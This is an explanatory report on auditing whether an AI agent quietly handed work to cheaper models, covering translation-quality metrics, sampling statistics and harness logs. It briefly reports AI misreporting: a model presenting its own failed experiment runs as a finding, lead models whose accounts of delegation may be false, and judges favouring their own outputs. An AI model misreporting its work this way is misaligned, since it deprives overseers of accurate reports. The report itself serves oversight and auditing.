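The segment-level figures for the two years use different measures, so they don't show how much QE improved. But the ranking has changed, and the best prompted models now beat chrF at both levels without using a reference. This may be partly because WMT26's references were machine translations that people had edited or software had selected, while WMT25's were human translations from scratch.

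A correlation of 0.736 is still a long way from certainty. If the differences in both sets of scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of $r$ means that the automatic and human scores agree on which of two translations is better with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Agreement comes to about 76% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 64% for CometKiwi, compared with 50% for guessing. It will be higher for pairs that differ a lot in quality and lower for close ones.

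Machine error explains only part of the remaining disagreement. Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, prompts a language model to check a translation against a list of possible problems. On 651 pairs of translations, it agreed with expert-revised scores 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the ten human annotators. Only three of the ten did better than TransRubric. Its scores also varied much less between runs than scores varied between annotators, but a judge that repeats the same mistake would also score consistently.

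Developers have already started to replace metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX with language models as judges. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Berard and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol because, in the company's own tests, those two metrics no longer matched human ratings well. An operator may be able to use a cheaper judge. The WMT26 findings paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme.

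A small difference in average scores can be statistically significant and still not matter to readers. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two translation systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance of a significant difference. When GPT-4.1 did the scoring, a gap of 1.5 points was enough for its own scores, but the gap had to reach 6.1 points before human scores were that likely to differ significantly. If an auditor finds that the cheap model's segments average 2 points lower, the difference in scores is probably real, but human raters might not find a difference in the translations.

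### Finding the segments that need no review

Operators need to know which segments they can leave alone, and rarely need a precise score. WMT26 introduced a competition on detecting error-free segments. A segment counts as error-free if a human annotator gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. Competing systems answer true or false for each segment and can't use a reference.

The organisers measure success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of segments that a system correctly calls error-free and faulty, and $FP$ and $FN$ the numbers that it wrongly calls error-free and faulty, then

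$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The score is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesses. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't reward a system for giving the more common answer every time.

Suppose a cheap model translated 1,200 segments, 720 of them error-free and 480 faulty. A detector approves 600 segments, of which 510 are error-free. Its MCC is 0.51. The operator has only half the segments to review, but will publish 90 faulty ones unreviewed. The detector also sent 210 good segments to review, which costs money but harms nobody. MCC treats the two classes symmetrically, so an operator should also look at precision, the share of approved segments that are error-free, which is 85% here.

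Most detectors apply a threshold to a QE score. The organisers warn that their own threshold of 85 depends on how the annotators worked and shouldn't be carried over to other scores. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, faced this problem with their entry because WMT26 was using a new annotation method and they had no earlier data from it. They compared prompts by how well the scores separated good translations from bad ones at every threshold. From the best prompts, they chose one whose MCC stayed fairly steady when the threshold moved a little, even if another had a higher peak MCC.

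Garland and Berger's final prompt asks GPT-5.4 for only a score, with no reasoning, error list or justification. It handles up to 20 segments at a time to save tokens. Scoring WMT26's whole test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. An operator has an easier problem than they did, because a translator can check a few hundred segments from the operator's own files, which is enough to set a threshold on the right kind of text.

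FACET needs no numerical threshold because it approves a segment when none of its passes finds an error that counts. The result instead depends on how readily the model reports trivial errors. Kim and colleagues had to discard the mildest consistency errors because the model was treating ordinary grammatical endings as inconsistencies.

### Scores that mean different things in different languages

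A score of 80 in German may not represent the same quality as a score of 80 in Thai. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this with artificial translations of controlled quality in several languages. Nine widely used metrics gave different scores to equally good translations in different languages, so averaging a metric's scores across languages gave results that conflicted with human judgement.

If a QE system scores everything in Thai 10 points too low, an operator who applies one threshold to a multilingual job will pay to redo good Thai translations and may conclude that the agent used a weaker model for Thai.

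*XQ-MEval* proposes adjusting the scores so that their distributions line up across languages. The adjustment has to be calculated from translations of known quality, because giving every language in a job the same average score would erase any real differences, including those that arise when a cheap model is good at German and bad at Thai. Artificial errors may also differ from the ones that current models make. It is safer to compare the suspect translations with others in the same language, ideally of the same source text.

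Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post (2026) developed PEAR, a family of QE systems that read a source segment and two translations and predict which is better and by how much. On WMT24 data, PEAR did better than systems that had the same training data and underlying models but scored one translation at a time. An auditor could have the strong model re-translate some of the cheap model's segments and compare the two versions with PEAR. Doing this for the whole file would cost as much as having the strong model translate it in the first place.

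### Languages with little data

QE systems are least reliable in languages with few speakers or little text online, which are also the languages that cheap translation models translate poorly. For example, FACET's WMT26 rankings for English to Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy, put the open model GPT OSS 120B first, although its average rank over all 21 language pairs was 18.4. A human translation from scratch came 15th in Ladin. The more likely explanation is that FACET's small judging model can't tell good Ladin from bad, though GPT OSS 120B may be unusually good at the language.

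(FACET has trouble with human translators in better-known languages too. Machine translations that people had edited had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge may reward polish, or that it may penalise translators who depart from the structure of the source.)

Automatic scoring systems can even miss that a translation is in the wrong language. In WMT25, some models wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, or Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether scoring systems could identify translations that a human had rated below 10 out of 100, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight for each system. In Serbian, the second human annotator's F1 was 86% and the best automatic system's was 74%. In Egyptian Arabic, the figures were 98% and 84%. However, a control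 that was given only the source text scored 76% in Egyptian Arabic, probably because so many translations were bad that flagging every translation worked fairly well.

Simple programs can catch some of these failures. WMT26's organisers suggest checking the output's language, its length relative to the source, and whether the file's formatting is intact. Checking for Cyrillic letters would have caught the Serbian error, and comparing the numbers in the source and translation would catch the 50 minutes in the pump manual. Telling Egyptian from standard Arabic is harder, because they share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary.

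A stronger judge may help in rare languages, but operators can't easily confirm that it does. Garland and Berger entered a second version of their system, with a newer model for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, because they could not tell which version would be better. None of their team spoke Northern Sámi, so they had to test on sentences they had damaged at random. An operator who needs to rely on the result in a language like this still has to pay someone who reads the language.

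### When one score both selects and evaluates

A QE score stops being a fair measure once someone has used it to choose the translations. Suppose an agent writes two translations of each segment and keeps the one with the higher score. Treat the score as true quality plus an independent error, both following a bell curve, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ across translations of the same segment. Picking the higher score raises the average score by

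$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The average quality rises by only a fraction of that:

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}=r^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and quality. If both standard deviations are 5 points, the score rises by 4 points and the quality by 2. With the WMT26 segment-level correlations standing in for $r$, the real share of the improvement would be 54% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 18% for CometKiwi. Those shares are probably too low, because noise in the human ratings also lowers the correlations.

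The same thing happens when a developer trains a translation model to score well on a metric, or when a QE-based cascade keeps only the cheaper model's high-scoring translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use QE to choose between candidate translations. A human ranking later replaced the automatic one.

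Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by removing translation systems that might have used metrics in this way. COMET-22's system-level agreement with human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and CometKiwi's from 0.526 to 0.551, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.840. Developers often optimise for the COMET family, so removing those systems should improve its agreement most. GPT-4.1 may lose that advantage as more developers train with language models as judges.

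The obvious remedy is to evaluate the translations with a different metric from the one used to select them, and the second metric should also be of a different kind. COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on the same human ratings, so they are likely to share some errors and may overrate the same translations. An auditor often can't find out which metric a seller used, but can avoid the problem by having people rate a sample. Combining those ratings with automatic scores makes better use of a small number of ratings.

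### Code, research and summaries

Other kinds of delegated work have no equivalent to the marked translation errors that WMT has collected over years, so an operator can't expect to find a counterpart to CometKiwi or MetricX for them. A prompted model can still score a summary or a research report, but the accuracy figures above don't apply to those scores.

FACET's division of the work carries over to summaries. A checker can compare each statement in a summary with the original document, just as the accuracy pass compares a translation with its source, and can judge the writing from the summary alone. Omissions are harder to judge because a summary, unlike a translation, should leave out most of the source, so the checker has to know what the reader needs. In research, a checker can compare a claim with the page it cites, but it has no fixed source text that would show what the worker failed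 to look for.

For code, tests can partly replace a score. They check what the program does and don't need calibrating for each programming language. But if the worker can see the tests and keeps changing the code until it passes, the result is being evaluated with the same tests used to select it. An operator can withhold some tests and run them only at the end.

WMT's control systems are also worth copying. Before relying on a model to judge delegated work, an operator can have an expert rank a few dozen pairs of outputs and see how often the judge agrees. The operator can then repeat the test without showing the judge the source document or the original request. If the judge agrees with the expert just as often, its scores probably reflect how well the worker writes, and it would likely miss a wrong number in a well-written sentence.

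## Estimating quality loss from a sample of outputs

QE scores don't measure whether the strong model would have done better, but an operator can find out by having the strong model redo a random sample of the work and comparing the two versions. The operator can then estimate the quality loss across the whole job without paying to redo all of it.

### Redoing the work from the same brief

For the 4,000-segment translation, the audit has five steps:

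1. Pick 200 segments with a random number generator. The agent should have no say in the choice and no way to predict it.
2. Give the strong model the brief that the worker received, with the same source text, glossary and neighbouring segments. Turn subagents off, or the strong model might pass the segment to a cheap model again.
3. Put the two translations side by side in random order and remove anything that names a model.
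4. Have the same person or scoring system rate both versions from 0 to 100.
5. For each segment, subtract the original's score from the new version's score, then average the differences.

Suppose the differences average 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of 15. (These numbers, like all the others for the translation job, are invented.) The standard error is $15/\sqrt{200} \approx 1.06$, so the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.3 to 5.5 points.

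Comparing two versions of the same segment cancels out much of the variation between easy and hard segments, and between strict and lenient raters. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured the benefit on six sets of human ratings from WMT. Rating the two systems on different segments increased the variance of the estimated difference by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. With a 181% increase, an operator would need 2.8 times as many ratings for the same precision.

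A worker usually translates a block of a few hundred segments under one brief, so one misunderstood instruction can affect the whole block. The sample should therefore include segments from every worker's block. Checking 200 segments from a single block would mostly show how that one worker did.

The harness has to save the brief so that the strong model can work from the same one as the worker. If the operator has to write a new brief, it may mention a glossary that the lead model left out, and the strong model's translation would then be better for a reason unrelated to the model. Other kinds of work need more than the brief. For code, the operator also needs the project's files as they were when the worker started. For web research, some pages will have changed, and the strong model has an unfair advantage if it reads a correction published after the worker finished.

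Giving both models the same brief also means the audit can miss errors caused by the brief itself. Suppose the lead model never told the worker that the client's word for the pump is *bomba*. Both models may write *electrobomba*, in which case the audit will find no loss. Likewise, a stronger subagent would not have helped the lead model that asked about a film when it needed a fact about a novel.

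To detect a bad brief, the operator can add a third version, in which the strong model works from the original request. Suppose the delegated translations average 70 points, and the strong model averages 73 with the same brief and 78 with the original request. The weaker model then accounts for 3 points of the loss and the poor brief for 5. This version is more expensive because the strong model has to read the background material that the brief was meant to replace.

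### How many pairs the audit needs

Let $\Delta$ be the true average loss, $s$ the standard deviation of the paired differences and $n$ the number of pairs. The standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The usual test reports a loss if the measured average is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The measured average varies around the true one, and it has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. An 80% chance of detecting the loss, known as 80% power, therefore requires a true loss of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

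$$\Delta = \frac{2.80\,s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad n = \left(\frac{2.80\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $s$ = 15 and $n$ = 200, the audit can reliably detect a loss of about 3 points or more. The standard deviation $s$ would be above zero even if the strong model did all the work, because that model translates the same segment differently each time and raters are inconsistent. An operator can estimate $s$ from a pilot of about 30 pairs.

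The audit needs many more pairs when the agent downgraded only part of the job. If 10% of the segments went to a cheap model and each lost 8 points, the average loss over the file is only 0.8 points. The table shows how many pairs the audit then needs. The last column applies the finite-population correction, $n/(1+n/N)$, where $N$ is the number of segments to draw from. This lowers the number because a large sample leaves less of the file unseen.

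| Invented case | Average loss in the sampled group | Pairs for 80% power | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every segment loses 3 points | 3.0 | 196 | 187 |
| 30% of segments lose 8 points | 2.4 | 306 | 285 |
| 10% of segments lose 8 points | 0.8 | 2,756 | 1,632 |
| The same 10%, but the operator samples only those 400 segments | 8.0 | 28 | 26 |

The third and fourth rows describe the same downgrade. Mixing the bad segments with nine times as many good ones divides the average loss by 10, which multiplies the required sample by 10², or 100. Knowing which segments the agent delegated can therefore reduce the number to review by about 99%.

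Human rating is the slowest part. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a translation-rating tool that WMT26 used for its human evaluation. In the paper's trial, ten bilingual annotators took an average of 124 seconds per item to mark errors and give a score. At that speed, rating both versions of 200 segments would take about 14 hours, and rating both versions of 2,756 segments would take about 190 hours.

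If the audit finds no significant loss, the operator still has to check the confidence interval. An operator who can tolerate a loss of up to 2 points needs the whole interval to be below 2. If the true loss is zero, a sample of 441 pairs has an 80% chance of producing such an interval.

Averages can also hide how many outputs are usable. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, using the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. An operator can set a pass mark in the same way, then count the segments where only the strong model's version passes and those where only the delegated version does.

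Raters can also choose the better of two versions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, calculated that about 114 comparisons give 90% power to detect a true win rate of 65%. Choosing is quicker than scoring, but a loss due to a missing comma counts the same as a loss due to a dangerous mistranslation.

### Searching for individual downgraded segments

An operator who only wants to know whether the agent used a cheap model at all needs far fewer checks. Suppose the agent downgraded 10% of the segments and a check always recognises a downgraded one. Each random check has a 90% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that $n$ checks all miss is $0.9^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one downgraded segment, that must be no more than 5%:

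$$0.9^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} = 28.4$$

The operator therefore needs 29 checks. If a check detects only half of the downgraded segments it examines, each check has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of finding one. The condition becomes $0.95^n \le 0.05$, which gives $n \ge 58.4$, or 59 checks.

These 59 checks can prove that a downgrade happened, but unlike the 2,756 pairs, they don't measure whether the job lost quality or how much. Clean results also don't prove that the agent used the strong model throughout. Even if 29 perfect checks find no downgrades, a downgrade rate just under 10%, or nearly 400 segments, is still plausible.

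The calculation also assumes that the check never flags a segment that wasn't downgraded. If it wrongly flags 5% of such segments, the chance of at least one false alarm in 59 checks of a job with no downgrading is $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or 95%. A single flag would then be almost worthless as evidence, and the operator would have to compare the number of flags with the number expected if nothing was downgraded. The check would flag 5% of segments in a job with no downgrading. If 10% of segments were downgraded and the check flagged half of those, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. Telling those two rates apart with 80% power takes about 220 checks.

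### Sampling more where errors are expensive

A simple random sample gives every segment the same chance of being selected. If 200 of the 4,000 segments are safety warnings, a sample of 200 will contain only about 10 of them. With 10 pairs, the audit can reliably detect only losses of about 13 points or more, which is far too coarse for the text that matters most.

Stratified sampling fixes this by dividing the job into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Let $W_h$ be group $h$'s share of the job, $\bar d_h$ its average loss in the sample, $s_h$ the standard deviation of its differences, and $c_h$ the cost of losing one point there. The estimated average loss over the job and the most efficient sample sizes for estimating its total cost are

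$$\hat\delta = \sum_h W_h\,\bar d_h \qquad\qquad n_h \propto W_h\,c_h\,s_h$$

Suppose a point lost in a safety warning matters 20 times as much as one lost elsewhere, and the standard deviation is 15 in both groups. The 3,800 ordinary segments get a total weight of 3,800, and the 200 warnings get 200 × 20 = 4,000. A sample of 200 pairs should then have about 97 ordinary segments and 103 warnings. The smallest reliably detectable loss in the warnings falls from 13 points to about 3 after the finite-population correction, while for ordinary text it rises from 3 points to a little over 4.

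The average loss over the file must weight each group's average loss by its share $W_h$. Suppose the warnings lost 6 points each and the ordinary segments lost 1. The weighted average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25 points. A plain average over the 200 sampled pairs would give 3.5, because warnings make up half the sample but only 5% of the file.

An agent's job may also include different types of subtask, such as searching, coding and writing. Each type needs its own sample and result, because a 5-point loss in a summary can't be compared with a 5% drop in passed tests. If the harness recorded which subtasks the lead model delegated, the most useful division is between delegated and non-delegated subtasks, as the 28 pairs in the earlier table show. An operator can also group segments by QE score and sample more heavily from the low-scoring ones, where serious errors are more likely. High-scoring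 segments must still have some chance of selection, and the average must be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Looking at results as they arrive

Some agents work every day, so there is never a complete set of outputs to sample. The operator can instead select each completed subtask with a fixed probability, say 5%, and have the strong model redo it. The operator should make this selection after the worker has finished, so that neither model can treat audited work differently.

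An operator who checks the running average after every batch will be tempted to stop as soon as it shows a significant loss. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If quality has not changed and the operator applies the usual 5% test after each of five equal batches, at least one test will show a significant loss or gain about 14% of the time.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the five looks and require a p-value below 1% each time. A less strict rule, which the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977 for clinical trials, sets the threshold at 1.58% for each look and still keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The maximum sample must be about 23% larger than for a single test with the same power, but the audit can end early if the damage is severe. With looks after every 40 pairs and a true loss of 8 points, Pocock's rule has about an 83% chance of detecting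 the loss at the first look.

Someone who watches the results can also influence the ratings, for instance by replacing an annotator whose scores look wrong. Pearmut shows rankings only if the organiser explicitly asks for them. Zouhar and Kocmi say this is to avoid "mid-campaign decisions and bias".

Pocock's rule requires the operator to set the number of looks in advance. An operator who monitors with no planned end can use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. They are wider than ordinary intervals at the same sample size, so small losses take longer to confirm.

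### Language models as judges

Fourteen hours of human rating is a lot for one translation file, so many operators will ask a language model to compare the versions instead. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists biases that earlier studies found in such judges, including biases toward answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judge's own output. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of the position bias. Bias toward the judge's own output is a bigger problem for this audit, because the strong model wrote one of the versions and is also the obvious choice of judge.

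Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For model $j$'s answer, let $r_{kj}$ be the rank that judge $k$ gave it, where 1 is best. The bias is the difference between the average rank from the other seven judges and the rank from the answer's own author:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

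This compares rankings of the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased merely because it writes good answers. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges collectively ranked Claude Opus 5's answers best, but it still ranked them 0.97 places higher than the other judges did.

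The doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so the experiment doesn't show which judges were closest to expert opinion. But the eight models can't all have been right about their own answers, because all eight answers can't deserve a higher place in the same ranking.

Hiding the authors' names does little to prevent this. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. Ansari and colleagues think the judges respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which the blinding in step 3 of the audit would not remove.

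Using a more capable judge may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Yang, Hu and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), found across 20 models that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

Self-preference makes a difference in authorship look like a difference in quality. Suppose a cheap model translated the whole file exactly as well as the strong model would have, but the strong model, acting as judge, gives its own translations 4 extra points. An audit of 200 pairs would then report a significant loss about 96% of the time, and a larger sample would make this false result even more likely. The scores would be fairly good evidence of which model wrote a translation, but a poor basis for deciding whether to redo it. If the strong model had translated the file itself, both versions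 would be its own and the bias would mostly cancel out.

A judge from a third developer is safer, because one from the lead model's developer may share the lead model's style. Ansari and colleagues found that models ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. That average includes each model's own answer, so it doesn't measure how much a model favours a sibling. They recommend panels of judges from several families, but a panel can still share a bias, such as the one towards length. In the medical test, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after allowing for which model wrote it. This bias is more likely to matter when comparing research reports, which may differ in length, than translations of the same sentence, which are usually about equally long.

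Research reports also need a judge that can see how the worker reached its result. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A judge that saw only the report might well have praised the finding.

### Correcting automatic scores with a few human ratings

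An operator can use prediction-powered evaluation to combine a few reliable ratings with many biased ones. In the translation example, the strong model could redo 1,000 segments instead of 200. An automatic judge would score all 1,000 pairs, and people would score a random 200 of them.

Let $\bar y_L$ be the average loss that people found in the $L$ = 200 pairs they rated, $\bar f_L$ the average loss that the automatic judge found in the same pairs, and $\bar f_U$ the average it found in the other $U$ = 800. The formula that Gao and colleagues use is equivalent to

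$$\hat\delta = \bar y_L + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_U - \bar f_L\big)$$

Suppose people find an average loss of 3.0 points in the 200 pairs. The automatic judge's scores show an average loss of 2.0 points in the same pairs and 1.5 in the rest, which suggests that the 200 pairs happened to include more than their share of bad segments. With $\lambda$ = 0.8, the estimate becomes 3.0 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 2.0) = 2.6 points.

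A constant bias in the judge's scores cancels out in this formula. If the judge gives the strong model 4 extra points every time, both $\bar f_U$ and $\bar f_L$ rise by 4 and their difference stays the same. A bias that varies from segment to segment makes the judge less useful, but the estimate is still right on average because people rated a random sample.

The weight $\lambda$ reflects how closely the automatic differences follow the human ones:

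$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+L/U)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The operator estimates $\lambda$ from the pairs that have both kinds of score. If the two kinds of score are unrelated, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the formula relies almost entirely on the human ratings.

The saving depends on the correlation $r$ between the human and automatic differences. Compared with using the 200 human-rated pairs alone, the variance falls by a share of

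$$\frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2$$

When $U$ is much larger than $L$, this is approximately $r^2$, which is also the share of human ratings the operator can do without. Gao and colleagues call the average of $r^2$ over all pairs of systems the prediction-powered saving ratio. In their example, a ratio of 0.4 means 40% fewer human-rated segments for the same precision, which would require a correlation of about 0.63.

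The WMT26 results give a rough idea of how much current judges could reduce the variance. The squared correlations are 54% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 18% for CometKiwi. In the example with 800 extra pairs, Gemini would reduce the variance by 43%, and the smallest reliably detectable loss would fall from 3.0 to 2.2 points. The real reduction is probably smaller, because WMT26 calculated its correlations across many translation systems, some much better than others, and judges can assess large differences in quality more easily than the difference between two similar models.

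Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing small samples from WMT data in which people had rated every translation, so they knew the true difference. They used 20 to 200 human-rated segments and 800 others. GEMBA, a prompted language model, gave very narrow confidence intervals when used alone, but these contained the true difference only about 30% of the time instead of 95%. Correcting the intervals with human ratings raised this to close to 95%, and they were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. BLEU, an older metric that counts matching word sequences, also narrowed the intervals, but by much less than MetricX did.

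The method saves human time but requires more translations from the strong model, because the automatic judge needs both versions of every segment. At 5 cents per segment, the 800 extra translations would cost $40. If Gemini's 43% held, they would be as useful as having people rate about 150 more pairs, which would take over 10 hours.

Gao and colleagues found in simulations that when few segments have human ratings, the standard test too often detects differences that don't exist, because the estimate of $\lambda$ is unreliable. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the paired differences many times and checks how often this produces a result as large as the real one.

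The human ratings also have to be independent of the automatic ones. Pearmut can show annotators a QE system's error marks for them to correct. This is meant to make rating more efficient, but an annotator who accepts a wrong mark copies the QE system's mistake into the human score, where the formula can't correct it.

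## Records that show which model did the work

An audit needs far fewer comparisons if the operator knows which segments a cheap model translated. An operator who runs the harness can often find this out from its records, which take almost no effort to keep. The lead model's own account of which model did what can be false, so it can't replace these records.

### What a useful record holds

For each subtask, the operator needs to know who started the worker, which model the lead model asked for, which model answered, and what happened to the output. An invented record for one worker in the translation job might look like this:

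```
worker            a3f2, started by the main session
brief             "Translate segments 1-500 of manual.csv ..."
model requested   haiku
model reported    claude-haiku-5-5
tokens            25,000 in, 25,000 out
price             $0.15
report            "Done. Output saved in part1.csv."
used in           final.csv, rows 1-500 (480 unchanged, 20 edited)
```

The record needs both model lines because they can differ. With a record like this for every worker, the operator can list every segment a cheap model wrote and draw the audit sample from that list.

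The last line is the hardest to get, because harnesses don't normally track where a worker's text ends up. In a translation job, the operator can have each worker save its output in a separate file, then run a script to compare those files with the finished one row by row. For code, Claude Code can log each file edit with the ID of the subagent that made it. Research is harder to trace because the lead model usually paraphrases a worker's report, so someone has to read that report to see which claims came from it.

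### What current tools record

Claude Code can export its records in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how programs log what they do. OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for recording the work of AI agents. It calls each timed step a span and a tree of spans a trace. The table compares the fields Claude Code exports with the fields in those conventions, based on Anthropic's monitoring documentation as of late November 2026 and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

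| What the operator needs | Claude Code | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the worker | IDs of the subagent and its parent | Agent and conversation IDs, and the nesting of spans |
| Model requested | In the logged tool call, if the operator turns on tool details | A field for the requested model |
| Model reported | On each request and at the end of the subagent's run | A separate field, recommended but not required |
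| Brief and report | Off by default in the export, but saved in local transcripts | Optional |
| Tokens | Yes | Recommended |
| Price | An estimate | No field |
| Use in the final answer | No | No |

Claude Code added the subagent and parent IDs in version 2.1.310. They matter because subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Anthropic says a nested subagent normally runs on the same model as the subagent that started it. If an Opus session gives a review to a Haiku subagent and that subagent starts four helpers, the helpers run on Haiku too, although the lead model chose Haiku only once.

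When a subagent finishes, Claude Code logs the model it was set to run on, the model that wrote its final response, and whether more than one model served its requests. The log therefore shows whether the model changed partway through, for instance because the first one was unavailable. After such a change, the subagent's report also opens with a warning, but the report goes to the lead model, which may not pass the warning on. The token total in the same log entry covers only the subagent's last request, so adding up these totals would badly understate the subagents' token use.

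An audit that reruns subtasks on a stronger model needs the full brief for each one, but the exported log would lose the end of many briefs. With tool details on, Claude Code logs the arguments of each tool call but cuts any value longer than 512 characters, which is fewer than 100 words of English. The full brief is in the transcripts that Claude Code saves on the user's machine. The operator can also have Claude Code save the full requests and responses, but these also contain the rest of the conversation.

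OpenTelemetry's agent conventions still have the status "Development", so the fields may change. The current version is in a new repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. Span names could mislead an auditor, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says the name of a model call's span should include the requested model. A list of spans can therefore show the strong model's name beside a call that a cheap model answered, and the auditor has to open the span to see which model answered.

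In late 2025, OpenAI's Codex saved each session in a file on the user's machine and could export OpenTelemetry events that named the model. An operator can find out what the installed version records about subagents by delegating a trivial task to a known cheap model and looking for that model's name in the logs. The same test is worth running on any harness, because Rombaut found that open-source coding agents differ in how they store state and handle multiple models.

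### How records go wrong

The most common problem is probably that the record doesn't exist. Claude Code exports no records until the operator turns telemetry on. Even then, Anthropic warns that if the destination is unreachable or rejects the data, Claude Code keeps working and by default drops the records without an error message. Killing the process can also lose the last few seconds of events. A log with no Haiku calls is therefore weak evidence that there were none, unless the operator has confirmed that the log is complete.

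Claude Code saves local transcripts without any set-up, but it puts each subagent's transcript in a separate file in a `subagents` folder. The main transcript contains the subagent's brief and report, but not the steps it took. By default, Claude Code deletes the subagent files after 30 days, which may be too soon if a client complains about a translation two months later. The `/tasks` command can't be used to check old work because it lists a successfully completed subagent for only 30 seconds.

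A record may also name an alias, a label such as "sonnet" that points to a particular version. In Anthropic's *Model configuration*, "sonnet" means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, Sonnet 4.6 on its AWS platform and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. These targets also change over time. If a user has set the model to "haiku", a session saved on Haiku 4.5 will resume on Haiku 5.5 once the alias points there, so parts of one job can come from different models under the same label. Even within one service, a subagent that requests "opus" normally gets the version the alias points to, but gets Opus 4.7 if the main conversation runs on it. The operator should log the full model name and, for work that has to be consistent, request the model by that name.

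Some calls to cheap models don't involve delegation. Claude Code also uses the model behind the "haiku" alias for background functions, according to Anthropic's list of settings. Counting these calls as downgrades would overstate how often agents delegate to cheaper models. Claude Code labels each request in its token and cost totals as "main", "subagent" or "auxiliary", so the operator can exclude the background calls.

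More careful logging can't fix the last problem, because the harness takes the model's name from the response, and a gateway between the harness and the provider can put any name there. OpenTelemetry warns that even the provider's name in a trace may be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models. Gu and Lin's relay, which diverted subagents' calls to a small model without any change to Claude Code, was a gateway of this kind. A relay built to deceive could label every reply "Opus", and the harness would log that name.

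An operator with a direct account can compare the harness's totals for each model with the provider's usage figures. A reseller's customer has no independent figures, so they would have to test the model's behaviour instead.

### One developer's logs

Mirin's 2026 log analysis, *36% of Your Claude Code Subagents Are Running on Haiku*, illustrates both the method and its pitfalls. It covers 24 hours of Claude Code telemetry from five projects. Mirin had set the model to Sonnet in every project and also used Opus, but had never chosen Haiku. Of 7,222 calls, 36.5% went to Haiku. Those calls cost about $8 of an estimated $354 total, or 2.3%.

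The 36% in the title is a separate figure, the share of Haiku calls that Mirin argued were doing work meant for a stronger model. The other Haiku calls were smaller and looked alike, with 300 to 2,000 input tokens, nothing read from the cache and exactly 32 output tokens. Mirin took these to be simple file lookups by Explore, Claude Code's search helper, which always ran on Haiku at the time. If both percentages are right, the larger calls made up about 13% of all calls.

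This reading of the larger calls is plausible, but part of the argument for it is weak. In 331 of these calls, Haiku read an average of 79,000 tokens from the cache, which Mirin took to be the main conversation's history. But a subagent also builds up its own history and re-reads it at every step, so the cached text could have been a subagent's history instead.

The 32-token calls may not have been file lookups either. A search helper has to write tool calls and a report, which are unlikely to always be the same length, so background calls seem a better explanation. That would also explain why some Haiku calls remained, though fewer, after Mirin replaced Explore with a version that ran on Sonnet. The labels in Claude Code's current records would distinguish the two kinds of call without guessing from token counts.

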